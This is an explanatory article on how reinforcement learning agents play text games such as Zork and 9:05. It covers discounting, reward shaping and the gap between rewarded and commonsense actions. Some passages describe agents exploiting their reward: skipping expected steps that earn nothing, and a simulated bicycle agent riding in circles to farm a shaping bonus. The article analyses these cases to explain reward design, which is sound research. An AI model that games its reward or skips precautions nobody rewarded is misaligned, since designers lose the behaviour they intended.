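# Why reinforcement learning agents skip commonsense actions in text games, and how commonsense knowledge changes what they do

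## How does a reinforcement learning agent play a text game?

A text game, also called interactive fiction, is a computer game in which the player reads a description of a place, types a command such as "open mailbox", and reads the result. The genre became popular in the early 1980s with *Zork*, a treasure hunt through an underground labyrinth. In the mid-2010s researchers began using text games to test reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from a number it receives after each action.

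Text games are a demanding test because their designers assume that players already know how doors, lamps and kitchens work, and the agent usually starts without that knowledge. Agents can also finish a game by a route that few people would take, as one did in *9:05*, a short game about someone who has overslept on a workday. An agent might do this because it lacks commonsense knowledge, or because the actions a person would take earn no reward.

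### States, actions and rewards

*Zork* starts the player in a field outside a white house with a boarded front door, and the opening description includes a small mailbox. If the player types "open mailbox", the game prints a message saying there is a leaflet inside. If the player then types "take leaflet", the game prints "Taken."

Côté, Kádár and colleagues (2018), in *TextWorld*, describe this kind of exchange in the standard terms of reinforcement learning. The *state* is everything the game program tracks, such as where the player is, which doors are locked and what is in the closed mailbox. The *observation* is the text on the screen, which at the first turn mentions the mailbox but not the leaflet inside it. The *action* is the command. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that usually equals the change in the game's score, and then the next observation.

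Most commands in a text game earn no reward. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) includes a transcript of a trained agent playing *Zork*. The agent's first five commands (open the mailbox, take the leaflet, go south, go east, open a window) earn nothing. The sixth takes it through the window into the kitchen and earns 10 points. The eleventh takes it down through a trap door and earns 25, and the fifteenth, taking a painting, earns 4. This is fairly typical. Côté and colleagues estimate that in most text games, even a player who makes no mistakes gets one positive reward every ten to twenty steps.

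The agent learns to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards in an episode (one play-through), with each reward shrunk according to how late it arrives. The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, sets the rate. If $r_k$ is the reward that comes $k$ steps after the first action, the return is

$$G = \sum_{k} \gamma^{k} r_{k}$$

With γ = 0.95, the discounted rewards in the *Zork* transcript add up to a return of $0.95^{5}\cdot 10 + 0.95^{10}\cdot 25 + 0.95^{14}\cdot 4 \approx 24.7$, compared with a game score of 39. If the agent had wandered for ten steps before taking the same actions, the score would still be 39, but the return would be about 14.8.

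A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action based on what it has observed. It often assigns a probability to each command. Training adjusts the policy to increase the agent's expected return.

Researchers can set the reward themselves instead of relying on the game's author. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with a Natural Language Action Space*, He, Chen and colleagues (2015) scored the endings of two games by hand and gave the agent a small penalty for every step before the end so that it would finish quickly.

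The agent never sees the state itself. Reinforcement learning researchers call this partial observability, and it is severe in text games. The commands "look" and "inventory" describe only the current room and the player's possessions. Côté and colleagues give the example of a locked blue chest. The right plan depends on whether the agent came across a blue key earlier, but the description of the chest is the same either way. The reply "Taken" is also ambiguous, since it may follow "take blue key" or "take red apple". An agent that reacts only to the latest text will confuse situations that call for different actions, so it needs some kind of memory.

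Three platforms supply many of the games in this research. Jericho, from Hausknecht and colleagues (2020), connects agents to games written for human players, fifty-six of them in the paper's published version, and uses each game's score as the reward. TextWorld, from Côté and colleagues, generates small games to order and by default rewards only the winning state. *Learning to Speak and Act in a Fantasy Text Adventure Game*, by Urbanek, Fan and colleagues (2019), presents LIGHT, a crowdsourced fantasy world of 663 locations where characters talk to one another as well as act. Researchers still use Jericho and TextWorld. *DORA Explorer* (2026) tests language-model agents on both and rates Jericho the hardest of its five environments.

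### Shrinking the space of commands

Text games don't give the player a list of legal moves. Hausknecht and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 700 words allows 240 billion four-word commands. *Zork* recognises 697 words and sometimes requires five-word commands, so there are about $1.64 \times 10^{14}$ possibilities at every step. Nearly all of them are gibberish, and an agent choosing at random would almost never try "open window".

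Jericho narrows the search with templates, which are command patterns with blanks, such as "put ___ in ___". It extracts them from the game's code. *Zork* has 237 templates with at most two blanks each, so the number of possible commands falls to $237 \times 697^{2}$, or about 115 million, which is still far too many to try one by one.

Listing only the *admissible actions* reduces the agent's choices by more. These are the commands that the game can parse and that would change its state at that moment. (The Jericho papers call them valid actions.) To find them, Jericho saves the game, fills a template with objects that are present, executes the command and checks whether the game's internal record of objects and places has changed. It then restores the saved game and tries the next candidate. *Language Decision Transformers with Exponential Tilt for Interactive Text Environments* (2023)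 points out that this method is slow and misses a few actions, but the resulting list is short. Hausknecht and colleagues estimated perhaps a hundred commands in 2019 and perhaps ten in the 2020 version, and a Microsoft Research post on its text-game agents gives 10 to 100.

This list helps the agent a great deal. It can reveal things the game's text has not mentioned. Microsoft Research shows a scene in which the list includes "take off watch" although no text has mentioned a watch. The list also lets an agent do well without understanding anything it reads. Researchers replaced every description and command with a meaningless code, always using the same code for the same text, and trained an agent from scratch on the codes. Its scores were comparable to those of agents that read English, and it beat the baseline in 3 of 12 games. A respectable score is therefore weak evidence that an agent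 knows what a lantern is, because the agent may only have learned which item on the list comes before points in that one game.

### Three agents that recur in the research

The agent in that experiment, and in the *Zork* transcript, was a DRRN (deep reinforcement relevance network). Ji He and colleagues designed it for games that offer a menu of choices, and Jericho's list of admissible actions provides such a menu for any supported game. One neural network converts the description into a vector, a list of numbers, and another does the same for each admissible action. The DRRN combines the two vectors into a single value, $Q(o,a)$, which estimates the return if the agent takes action $a$ after observation $o$ and then follows its policy. It picks an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. At the start of *Zork*, the trained network gave "open mailbox" a value of 15.78, "west"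 13.64, "north" 12.94 and "south" 12.68.

Learning consists of making successive estimates agree with each other. After each step the agent computes

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o',a') - Q(o,a)$$

where $o'$ is the new observation and $a'$ ranges over the actions now available, and it adjusts the network to bring δ closer to zero. At the trap door the network valued "down" at 31.94. The move paid 25, and the best next command, turning on the lantern, had a value of 7.35. With γ at 0.95 again, δ is $25 + 6.98 - 31.94$, or about 0.04, so there was almost nothing left to correct.

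One step earlier, the agent stood over the open trap door and preferred "take all" to going straight down. "Take all" picked up the lantern and a sword but earned no points, while going down earned 25. The network still valued "take all" at 28.88 and going down at 24.94. An action that earns no immediate reward can therefore have a high value if it leads to reward later.

Hausknecht and colleagues trained a separate DRRN for each game, on 1.6 million commands. The agents averaged 10.7 per cent of the available points across the games, compared with 1.8 per cent for random play. The *Zork* agent averaged 32.6 points out of 350.

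The KG-A2C agent from *Graph Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Natural Language Action Spaces* (Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht, 2020) composes its own commands. As it plays, it builds a knowledge graph, a set of facts stored as triples of subject, relation and object. Going down from the kitchen, for example, adds (kitchen, down, cellar). The graph serves as the agent's memory, which it needs because the game is only partially observable. The graph also restricts what the agent can type, because KG-A2C first chooses a template and then fills the blanks almost exclusively with things already in the graph. Since the graph records only what the agent has met in this game, it won't include the fact that milk needs refrigeration unless the game prints it.

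The "A2C" stands for advantage actor-critic, a training method that splits the work between two parts of the network. The actor is the policy; it gives each possible action a probability. The critic estimates $V(s)$, the return to expect from the current situation. After each action the method compares what happened with what the critic expected:

$$A = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$$

This difference is the *advantage*. Suppose the critic's estimate is 20 for the living room and 8 for the cellar, and going down earns a reward of 25. The advantage is then $25 + 7.6 - 20 = 12.6$, where 7.6 is the discounted value of the cellar, so training makes "down" more probable in that room. A negative advantage makes the action less probable. Training also moves the critic's estimate towards the result just observed. The reward is the only feedback on whether an action went well.

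KG-A2C matched or beat an earlier template-based agent in 23 of 28 games and reached 34 points in *Zork*. Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht also had ten people who knew the genre play *Zork* for the first time. Five reached about 40 points before a troll killed them, three died with between 5 and 15, and two got to about 70. The agent came close to the most common human result, but only after a great many attempts and with Jericho's help. During training, it also used the list of admissible actions as a hint about which templates and objects to favour. When Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht removed the hint, the agent scored zero in *Zork*.

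Q\*BERT, described in *How to Avoid Being Eaten by a Grue* (Ammanabrolu, Tien and colleagues, 2020), builds its graph by asking a language model questions at every step, such as "What is my current location?" and "What am I carrying?", and turning the answers into triples. KG-A2C uses a text-extraction tool and hand-written rules for this. The language model is ALBERT, a variant of BERT, with extra training on questions about text games other than the ones in the test. Q\*BERT chooses commands and is trained in the same way as KG-A2C. The better graph made learning faster but did not raise the final scores. To get further, the researchers had to add a bonus reward for discovering new facts and a way of backtracking when the agent got stuck.

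### What "common sense" refers to

Papers on text games regularly call for common sense, and they mean at least three things by it.

One kind of commonsense knowledge is facts about objects, such as that milk belongs in the fridge or that a key opens a lock. Hausknecht and colleagues describe a player who finds a locked chest. A person assumes that a key exists somewhere and that the chest is worth opening, and remembers to come back. An agent without such knowledge has "no reason to prefer opening a chest to eating it". Databases such as ConceptNet, a public collection of everyday facts, contain this kind of knowledge. It tends to affect the score because puzzles depend on it.

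Knowing a routine, such as washing before work, means knowing what people ordinarily do and in what order. An agent can't infer this from facts about soap and showers alone. It could know exactly what a shower does and still have no reason to take one. Skipping the shower has a consequence only if the game's author made something later in the game depend on it.

There are also social norms, such as paying for what you take. A game's rules mostly determine which actions are possible, not whether they are acceptable. In LIGHT, "steal" is one of the basic physical actions, alongside "give" and "hug". In *Zork*, the player can even score points by breaking the norm. The painting that earned the agent its 4 points hangs in a gallery that thieves have already stripped, and the description presents taking it as a chance to join them. The agent took the painting, collected the points, and dropped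 the painting on the next move.

For all three kinds, a *commonsense action* is one that most people would take in the situation described, whether or not the game rewards it.

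## What did the agent in 9:05 do, and what would a person have done?

In *Story Shaping*, Peng, Cui and colleagues (2023) trained two agents with the Q\*BERT design on a version of *9:05*. One learned from the game's reward alone, and the other earned extra reward for doing things that appear in a short story about a morning routine. In the paper's opening example, the agents can eat a Pop-Tart. The agent trained with the story eats it, and the other types "go west".

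In Adam Cadre's original 1999 game, the Pop-Tart is on a kitchen counter, and going west from the kitchen leads back to the living room and the front door. If Peng and colleagues kept that layout, the ordinary agent was on its way out of the house.

### The ordinary agent's results

In the opening text of Peng and colleagues' version, the player wakes up in the morning in a bedroom, with a bathroom to the south and a door to the living room to the east. A ringing telephone, a wallet and some keys are on the end table. The goal is to go to work. The player can do that immediately, or can first shower, change clothes and eat. Peng and colleagues describe these preparations as optional and say they make no difference to the outcome.

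During training, the agent earned points only for winning. For testing, Peng and colleagues kept the same map and commands but added a *commonsense score*, which gives 2 points for using the shower and 2 for eating the Pop-Tart, for a maximum of 4. Neither agent received these points during training.

The ordinary agent won all 20 of its test games, in 7.25 steps on average. Its commonsense score averaged 0.40, or 8 points over the 20 games. Those points came from a combined total of four showers and Pop-Tarts out of a possible forty, so in at least 16 games the agent neither washed nor ate. The agent trained with the story also won every game, but it took about nine more steps and did nearly everything on the list.

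These figures come from one trained agent that played the game 20 times with different random seeds, and they show that it consistently took the short route. The reward gives good reason to expect the same from newly trained agents, but these runs don't show how often that would happen.

### Does the player have to shower?

*Playing Text-Based Games with Common Sense* (Dambekodi, Frazier and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same university, describes the game differently. It says the player must shower and put on clean clothes before driving to work. It also reports that very few sequences of commands reach the end, that each takes 25 to 30 specific actions, and that the only reward is a single point at the finish. According to the paper, no agent composing its own commands had ever completed the game. Three years later, Peng and colleagues' ordinary agent, which also composed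 its own commands, finished in about seven steps.

Records of people playing Cadre's original mostly show what a person would have done. Cobbett printed a long transcript in *Crapshoot*, a PC Gamer column about obscure games. He gets out of bed, takes off his dirty clothes and tries to put on clean ones from the dresser. The command fails, with a message that this would be ridiculous for someone covered in mud and dried sweat. He tries to shower, but can't until he has put down everything he is carrying and taken off his gold watch. After the shower he heads for the front door naked, but he has to get dressed before he can leave.

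Cobbett didn't try walking out in the dirty clothes, but a reader of Jay Is Games' *9:05*, a review page with a walkthrough and comment thread, apparently did. At that point in their log of commands, the reader noted that the character was "too much of a mess to leave". This is only one player's shorthand, but it agrees with Dambekodi and colleagues and with the walkthrough, whose author tells players that they need to shower. So the shower and the clean clothes are almost certainly compulsory in the original.

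Breakfast is optional. The walkthrough includes eating the Pop-Tart after showering and dressing, but Cobbett reaches an ending without entering the kitchen. Dambekodi and colleagues write that the player must use the sink, the toilet and the shower to make progress, but this is wrong about the original game, since Cobbett uses neither the sink nor the toilet.

Counting commands confirms that the 2023 game was a different one. The agent won that game in 7.25 steps on average, but in the original, the quickest route to the driveway takes roughly ten commands: get up, go south, drop the clothes and watch, take a shower, go north, open the dresser, put on the clean clothes, go east, open the front door, go south. The player still has no car keys at that point, and finishing the day at the office takes more than twenty commands.

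Peng and colleagues must therefore have used a version without the compulsory shower, and probably one that ends sooner, perhaps when the player sets off or arrives at work. Their scoring differs as well, with 5 points for a win where Dambekodi and colleagues report 1. They don't list any changes, however, and they present the optional routine as a feature of Cadre's game. (The two releases that IFWiki's *9:05* lists, version 1.00 from 1999 and version 1.01 from February 2000, are both Cadre's own.)

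An agent that skips the shower in Cadre's game gets stuck in the house and never earns the point at the end. The researchers' 2023 version made washing optional, so skipping it saves time and carries no penalty, and the famous shortcut exists only because of that change.

### How the original ends

Cadre's game has a twist that neither group of researchers mentions when describing it.

In the original, the phone call comes from a furious colleague, who addresses the player as Hadley, complains that he is missing a nine o'clock presentation, and warns that someone called Bowman is going to fire him. The wallet contains a driver's licence and a company ID card in the name of Brian Hadley. Cobbett follows these clues. He drives to the offices of Loungent Technologies, gets in with the ID card, finds Hadley's cubicle and signs a form that Bowman has left there. Then he takes it to Bowman, who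 asks who he is.

Security guards wrestle the player character to the ground, and a television newsreader explains that he is a burglar. The night before, he broke into Hadley's house, killed him, hid the body under the bed and loaded the valuables into the car. Then he fell asleep, and in the morning he went to Hadley's office and tried to do Hadley's job. The game ends with him sentenced to life in prison.

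Cobbett points out that nothing in the game's text is false. The opening lines mention a tough night. The photograph on the licence looks much better than the player character. During the drive, the text expresses hope for no more slip-ups "on the job", which a player takes to mean the office. A player who types "look under bed" in the first room finds the corpse immediately.

A player who knows this can drive past the office and take the next ramp onto the freeway, and the character escapes. If the character drives past the ramp as well, he dies in a crash. Players who waited found that he dies of internal injuries at about a quarter to one. There is no ending in which he goes to work and keeps the job.

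### Common sense depends on what the player believes

Someone who thinks he is Brian Hadley, waking up dirty in his own bedroom, should wash, put on clean clothes and go to the office. If he instead knows he is a burglar with a dead man under the bed, he should leave the house without stopping to toast a Pop-Tart, and stay away from the office. The description of the bedroom is the same in both cases, but he should act differently because his beliefs about who he is are different. Most people would agree on what he should do in each case.

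This is another example of partial observability in text games, though an unusual one. The text on the screen doesn't settle what state the game is in, so the player fills in the rest from ordinary experience. People who wake up in a bedroom are usually in their own home, so the player sensibly but wrongly assumes that the character is too. That assumption also discourages the player from checking. Looking under the bed takes one command, but few people would think to search their own bedroom for a body.

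Cadre also relied on habits that players bring from other games. According to the Electronic Literature Directory, a catalogue of digital writing, interactive fiction often begins with mundane actions to orient the player before the real challenge. Players of *9:05* therefore treat the shower and the car keys as a warm-up. In a review also titled *9:05*, Mr Creosote (2010) likewise describes the game as playing on the conventions that games use to establish who the protagonist is.

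"What most people would do in this situation" is incomplete as a standard unless it specifies what those people believe. For *9:05*, the natural choice is what a reader would believe from the text on the screen. By that standard, going to work is the commonsense action even in the original, where it leads to prison.

Even a player who never suspects the twist has to decide whether there is time for breakfast. In the note that accompanied the release, Cadre (1999) tells players that they have badly overslept and will be in serious trouble unless they act fast. A shower takes six minutes of game time. After his, Cobbett saw that it was 9:36 and went out without eating. The reader who left the log on Jay Is Games, who had played before and was trying to reproduce a bug, answered the phone, went straight to the front door and tried to leave, and ate the Pop-Tart only after that failed. The walkthrough,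 by contrast, tells players to do "what most people do when they wake up: shower, dress, and eat breakfast".

Three people are a small sample, but their habits make eating the Pop-Tart seem a doubtful test of common sense in the original. Someone whose boss is about to fire him for lateness might well skip it. The shower is easier to defend as a test, because the character is filthy.

The opening text that Peng and colleagues print removes some of this difficulty. It mentions a ringing phone but no angry colleague, missed presentation or mud. With no sign that the player is late, breakfast is reasonable to expect, but other routines are plausible too. When Peng and colleagues gave ChatGPT nearly the same opening and asked what the player would do before work, they got three different routines, none of which included food. One included a shower, getting dressed and a cup of coffee. Another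 had the player answer the phone, check for the wallet and keys, and use the bathroom. The last added brushing teeth and some exercise. A language model's answers are only indirect evidence about people, but an agent that followed any of these routines would have looked normal and scored at most 2 out of 4.

The low score is still informative because the ordinary agent wasn't following another routine that went uncounted. It averaged 7.25 steps, which left little room for anything beyond getting to work.

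### Was leaving at once a failure?

By the score, it was a complete success. The agent won every game, and it did so quickly.

There is a reasonable case for accepting what the agent did. Its only goal was to earn the reward, and it did. Skipping breakfast harmed nobody in the game. If the designers wanted the agent to shower, they could have rewarded it for showering or kept Cadre's rule that the player can't leave the house while dirty. A score is also easy to check, whereas judging what a person would do requires choosing a set of beliefs and, often, a culture. Dambekodi and colleagues define commonsense knowledge as something that many people in the same society or culture share.

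The argument for the other standard is that people leave obvious steps out of their instructions. Someone who asks a friend to get to work by ten doesn't add that the friend should wash first, because anyone would assume it. Peng and colleagues are interested in tasks where the designer cares about how the agent reaches the goal as well as whether it does. They argue that people can work more safely alongside systems that behave as people expect. Skipping a shower is harmless, but an agent trained with the same reward would also learn to skip any other precaution that nobody had thought to reward.

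Peng and colleagues also asked people to compare transcripts from the two agents. For *9:05*, about 64 per cent thought the story-trained agent's actions showed more common sense, 9 per cent chose the ordinary agent, and the rest saw no difference. These percentages fit a panel of eleven people, in which case seven chose the story-trained agent and one chose the ordinary agent. When asked which transcript made it easier to understand why the agent acted as it did, given its goal, slightly more raters chose the ordinary agent's, which would be five votes to four on a panel of that size. Some of those who preferred it said the shorter game was easier to follow.

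Eleven raters are too few to settle much, and the one-vote difference means nothing by itself. But their answers are what we would expect if both standards have some merit. The raters could see what the ordinary agent was doing and why, and most still thought it had left out something a sensible person would have done.

The word "failure" therefore describes the reward better than the agent. The agent learned to do what was rewarded, but the reward left out part of what the designers cared about. In Cadre's original, the two standards are closer, at least until the player leaves the house. A player who won't wash can't leave, so an agent that skipped the shower would also fail by the score.

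## Why does maximising reward lead the agent past breakfast?

In the version of *9:05* that Peng and colleagues used, a win was worth 5 points however long it took. But a slower win had a lower discounted return, because taking a shower and eating a Pop-Tart delayed the points without earning any.

### What nine extra steps cost

Peng and colleagues trained their agents with a discount factor of 0.9. The ordinary agent won in about 7 steps, so the 5 points came six steps after its first action, and its return was

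$$5 \times 0.9^{6} \approx 2.66$$

The story-trained agent, which washed and ate, took about 16 steps. Counting only the game's own reward, its return was

$$5 \times 0.9^{15} \approx 1.03$$

The full routine therefore costs 1.63, or about 60 per cent of what the agent could have had.

The step counts are rounded averages, and an efficient player could perhaps fit a shower and a Pop-Tart into fewer than 16 steps. The loss would then be smaller, but even if eating the Pop-Tart took a single command, the return would fall from 2.66 to 2.39. Any action that earns no reward and brings the win no closer reduces the return from that point on by a tenth.

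This loss reaches the policy through the advantage, the difference between what happened and what the critic expected. Suppose the agent is in the kitchen, four actions away from winning, and the critic has learned the correct value of that position, which is $5 \times 0.9^{3} \approx 3.65$. If the agent eats the Pop-Tart, it earns nothing and is still four actions away from winning. The advantage is

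$$0 + 0.9 \times 3.65 - 3.65 \approx -0.36$$

so training makes eating less probable the next time. If the agent instead takes a step towards the exit, its new position is worth 4.05, and the advantage is $0.9 \times 4.05 - 3.65$, or about zero. An agent that happened to eat breakfast in its early games would gradually learn to stop.

The ordinary agent did occasionally wash or eat in its test games, possibly because the training method includes a term that keeps some randomness in the policy to stop the agent from settling on one route too early.

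Nobody chose 0.9 with breakfast in mind. Peng and colleagues took the value from earlier work, where it had performed well on text games. Other values change the price of the routine:

| Discount factor | Return for a win at step 7 | Return for a win at step 16 | Cost of the routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.66 | 1.03 | 1.63 |
| 0.95 | 3.68 | 2.32 | 1.36 |
| 0.99 | 4.71 | 4.30 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

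Without discounting, both routes earn the same return, so the preference for the shortcut in this game comes from the discount. Removing the discount wouldn't make the agent eat breakfast, because it would have no reason to prefer either route. It would probably still learn the short one. Random exploration is more likely to find a short winning sequence than a particular long one, and once the agent wins every game, it can't increase its return any further.

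A step penalty would break the tie even without discounting. If every action subtracted 0.1 points, the seven-step win would be worth 4.3 points and the sixteen-step win 3.4. The penalty subtracts the same amount at each step, while discounting reduces the remaining reward by a percentage.

A step limit matters only if a route might exceed it. Peng and colleagues' test games ended after 50 steps, which was plenty for either route. With a limit of 12, the full routine would earn nothing. During training, even a generous limit can discourage showering, because an agent that still wanders a lot has less time to find the way out if it spends steps in the bathroom.

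All this changes if breakfast pays. Suppose Peng and colleagues had given the test version's points for the shower and the Pop-Tart, 2 each, during training as well, and the agent showered at step 4, ate at step 10 and won at step 16. Its return would be

$$2 \times 0.9^{3} + 2 \times 0.9^{9} + 5 \times 0.9^{15} \approx 3.26$$

which beats the shortcut's 2.66.

### Two reasons for skipping a shower

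Rewarding the agent for showering would give it a reason to wash, but wouldn't teach it anything about hygiene. In other games, the agent could gain a lot from an action but misses it because it doesn't know enough. Both problems can produce the same transcript, in which the player never showers, but they need different remedies.

A *knowledge gap* exists when the agent misses a rewarded action because it does not know enough. An *objective gap* exists when the agent skips an action that people expect, because that action earns no reward.

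An agent that skips the shower has a knowledge gap if, under the same reward, it would take the shower once it knew the complete map, the effect of every command and the reward for every outcome, and had enough computing time to find the best plan. If it would still skip the shower, it has an objective gap.

Whether skipping the shower in *9:05* shows a knowledge gap depends on how the game is scored. Dambekodi and colleagues gave their agents a point for getting into the shower, and their baseline agent got no further than the bathroom. A fully informed agent would have collected the point, so the baseline had a knowledge gap. In Peng and colleagues' version, the shower earned nothing and the player could leave without it, so a fully informed agent would skip it too, and with more confidence.

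An objective can reward an action indirectly. In Cadre's original, a dirty player can't leave the house, so any reward for finishing the game also rewards taking the shower. The reward must also be large enough to make up for the delay. If a shower added five steps to a seven-step win, it would reduce the return by about 1.09 at a discount factor of 0.9. Adding a reward of 0.1 for the shower would still leave an objective gap, because a fully informed agent would skip it.

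Knowing what people want doesn't close an objective gap either. The fully informed agent could know that most people wash before work, and even that its designers hoped it would wash too, but its training teaches it to act on that knowledge only if doing so raises the return.

An agent can lack both knowledge and incentive, as when it doesn't know what a shower is for and also earns no reward for using one. If researchers then supply facts about showers and see no change in behaviour, they can't conclude that the agent failed to learn the facts, because it may have learned them and had no use for them. Rewarding the agent for showering is a more informative experiment. If it still doesn't shower after a fair amount of training, and the reward is large enough to make up for the delay, it is missing some knowledge or hasn't explored enough to acquire it.

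The test's diagnosis depends on the reward the designer set, so the same omission can change category when the reward changes. This dependence is useful because it lets the designer see whether to work on the agent's knowledge or on the reward.

Researchers could come close to running the test on a game as short as Peng and colleagues' version. A program could use Jericho's save and restore functions to search short sequences of commands for the one with the highest return. This search would be infeasible in a long game such as *Zork*, so the fully informed agent remains a thought experiment there.

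### Scoring without understanding

A high score shows that an agent has closed at least some of its knowledge gap, but not that it understands what it reads.

In *Reading and Acting while Blindfolded*, Yao, Narasimhan and Hausknecht (2021) ran the experiment with meaningless codes described earlier. They trained the DRRN on 12 Jericho games, leaving out any in which it couldn't score. *9:05* was not among the 12. For each game and setting, they trained three agents, each for 100,000 steps on eight copies of the game at once.

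The standard DRRN tends to give similar sentences similar vectors. In the coded version, Yao and colleagues instead gave each text a fixed random vector, so even two descriptions that differed by one word had unrelated vectors. A person would probably find such a game unplayable.

In another version, the agent saw the commands in English but only the location's name in place of each description. In the living room in *Zork*, for example, the player can move a rug and uncover a trap door. This changes the full description, but the agent saw "Living Room" both before and after.

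Another version of the agent had an extra training task, meant to make it attend more to meaning. Given the descriptions before and after an action, it had to identify the action. It also earned a bonus for exploring where its answers were poor.

The table gives average scores at the end of training, over all 12 games and for three of them.

| What the agent received | Average share of available points | *Zork I* (of 350) | *Detective* (of 360) | *Pentari* (of 70) |
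|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | 21% | 39.4 | 290 | 26.5 |
| Location name only | 12% | 29 | 86.3 | 21.7 |
| Meaningless codes | 25% | 35.5 | 290 | 51.9 |
| Full text and the extra task | 23% | 43.1 | 290 | 37.2 |

The codes clearly didn't hurt performance overall, since the agent with codes scored lower than the full-text agent in only one game, *Zork I*. Its higher average is only weak evidence that the codes help, because most of the lead comes from *Pentari*, and three runs per game are too few for a small difference to mean much.

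At its best, the location-only agent scored close to the full-text agent, but it couldn't do so reliably. In *Detective*, it got as high as 350 but finished training with an average of 86. It couldn't tell situations apart, so it couldn't attach a good command to the right moment. A code distinguishes situations as well as an English sentence does. Yao and colleagues suggest that codes may even make learning easier, because they stay fixed while the rest of the network changes, and because one added word, such as the name of a key object, can make a situation far more valuable.

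Meaning mattered more when agents moved to a new game. Yao and colleagues trained agents on *Zork I*, then reused the part of each network that processes text in *Zork III*, with only 10,000 steps of further training. The agent that had learned the extra task scored about 1 point out of 7, while agents trained from scratch on *Zork III* for ten times as long scored about 0.4. The coded agent scored about 0.3, as one would expect, since its codes carry nothing over from one game to another. The ordinary full-text agent scored even lower, perhaps because its vectors had become too specialised for the first game's rewards.

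*On the Effects of Fine-tuning Language Models for Text-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that when agents start from a language model, the meanings the model already knows help them learn. Training the model further on the game could weaken its grasp of those meanings, which affected how the agents performed on tasks similar to the ones they had trained on.

Yao and colleagues caution that their setup made memorising easy, because the agents were trained and tested on the same game, with mostly predictable rewards and a short list of commands to choose from. The main runs also fixed the game's random events. When the researchers let these events vary, in one run per game, all three agents averaged about 17 per cent, so using the codes still didn't lower scores. They recommend removing the list of commands and testing agents on unseen games, but they didn't run those tests. The experiment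 therefore shows that agents can do without meaning in this common setup, but not whether they can in text games generally.

The short route in *9:05* looks easy to memorise in this way, because an agent could learn it as seven codes in a row without finding out what a Pop-Tart is. Teaching the agent what a Pop-Tart is wouldn't help if the reward stayed the same, since an agent that understood the text perfectly would still face a choice between 2.66 and 2.39.

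### Extra reward that leaves the best route unchanged

If the agent responds only to reward, an obvious remedy is to add more. *Reward shaping* adds extra reward to the game's own to guide learning. Researchers mostly use it when the game's reward is rare and the agent needs hints along the way.

A reward added as a hint can keep an agent from its goal. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's 1998 account of an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, 20 to 50 metres in radius, and collected the bonus on each lap.

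Klassen reduces the problem to an agent moving along a row of positions. Every step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore gains 2 points overall, and a step back loses 1. Each trip forward and back gains 1 point, so without discounting the agent can eventually score more by repeating it than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer first gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. A state closer to the goal might get a higher one. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives the game's reward plus

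$$F = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains a bonus when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses that bonus when it goes back. In Klassen's example, if the potential rises by 3 with each position, a step forward adds 3 points and a step back subtracts 3. An agent that goes back and forth then loses 2 points overall, the same as it would without the bonus.

The general result follows from adding up the bonuses over an episode. For an episode of $T$ steps, the discounted sum begins

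$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^{2}\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \dots$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The same happens to every potential between the first and the last, which is why mathematicians say that the sum telescopes. What remains is

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. If the other term vanishes, the bonuses change every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same, including which one is best.

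Bahrpeyma (2026) explains in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* when that term vanishes. In a task that never ends, it shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, such as a text game, the usual solution is to give every final state a potential of zero. Ng and colleagues proved the theorem for problems where the agent sees the full state, but in a text game the agent sees only part of it. According to *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024), Eck and colleagues extended the theorem to partially observable problems in 2016.

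Ng and colleagues also proved that any bonus without this form changes the best policy in some environments. A designer who uses such a bonus can't rule out that change without knowing more about the particular environment.

Now suppose a designer tries to use a potential to get the agent to eat breakfast. The potential is 0 at first, 2 once the player has eaten, and 0 again when the game ends. The agent eats the Pop-Tart with its third command and wins with its eighth. With γ at 0.9, it receives these bonuses:

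- Eating the Pop-Tart earns $0.9 \times 2 - 0 = 1.8$.
- Each of the next four steps costs 0.2, because $0.9 \times 2 - 2 = -0.2$.
- The winning step costs 2, because the potential drops back to zero.

After discounting, the 1.8 becomes 1.46, the four small losses total 0.50 and the last loss is 0.96. The losses therefore cancel the reward for breakfast exactly. The agent is left with the return for an eight-step win, 2.39, compared with 2.66 for leaving without eating.

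The potential must be zero when the game ends to guarantee that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. If it stayed at 2, the agent would keep a bonus worth $0.9^{8} \times 2 \approx 0.86$. Its return would rise to 3.25, and breakfast would become the better choice. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* explains that this leftover term can change which policy is best because the agent can influence which final state it reaches. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) deliberately allows nonzero potentials in final states, giving up the guarantee in exchange for faster learning.

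A designer who wants the agent to eat breakfast needs to give up the guarantee that extra reward won't change the agent's preferred route. A bonus that the agent keeps at the end rewards it for eating. The extra reward in Peng and colleagues' story training was of this kind, so it could change the route the agent preferred.

A bonus that obeys the theorem can still make learning faster. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that such a bonus has the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the agent's initial value estimates. The agent starts with a guess about which states are good and corrects it through experience. Bahrpeyma adds that the proof covers agents that store their values in a table and doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks like those in text-game agents.

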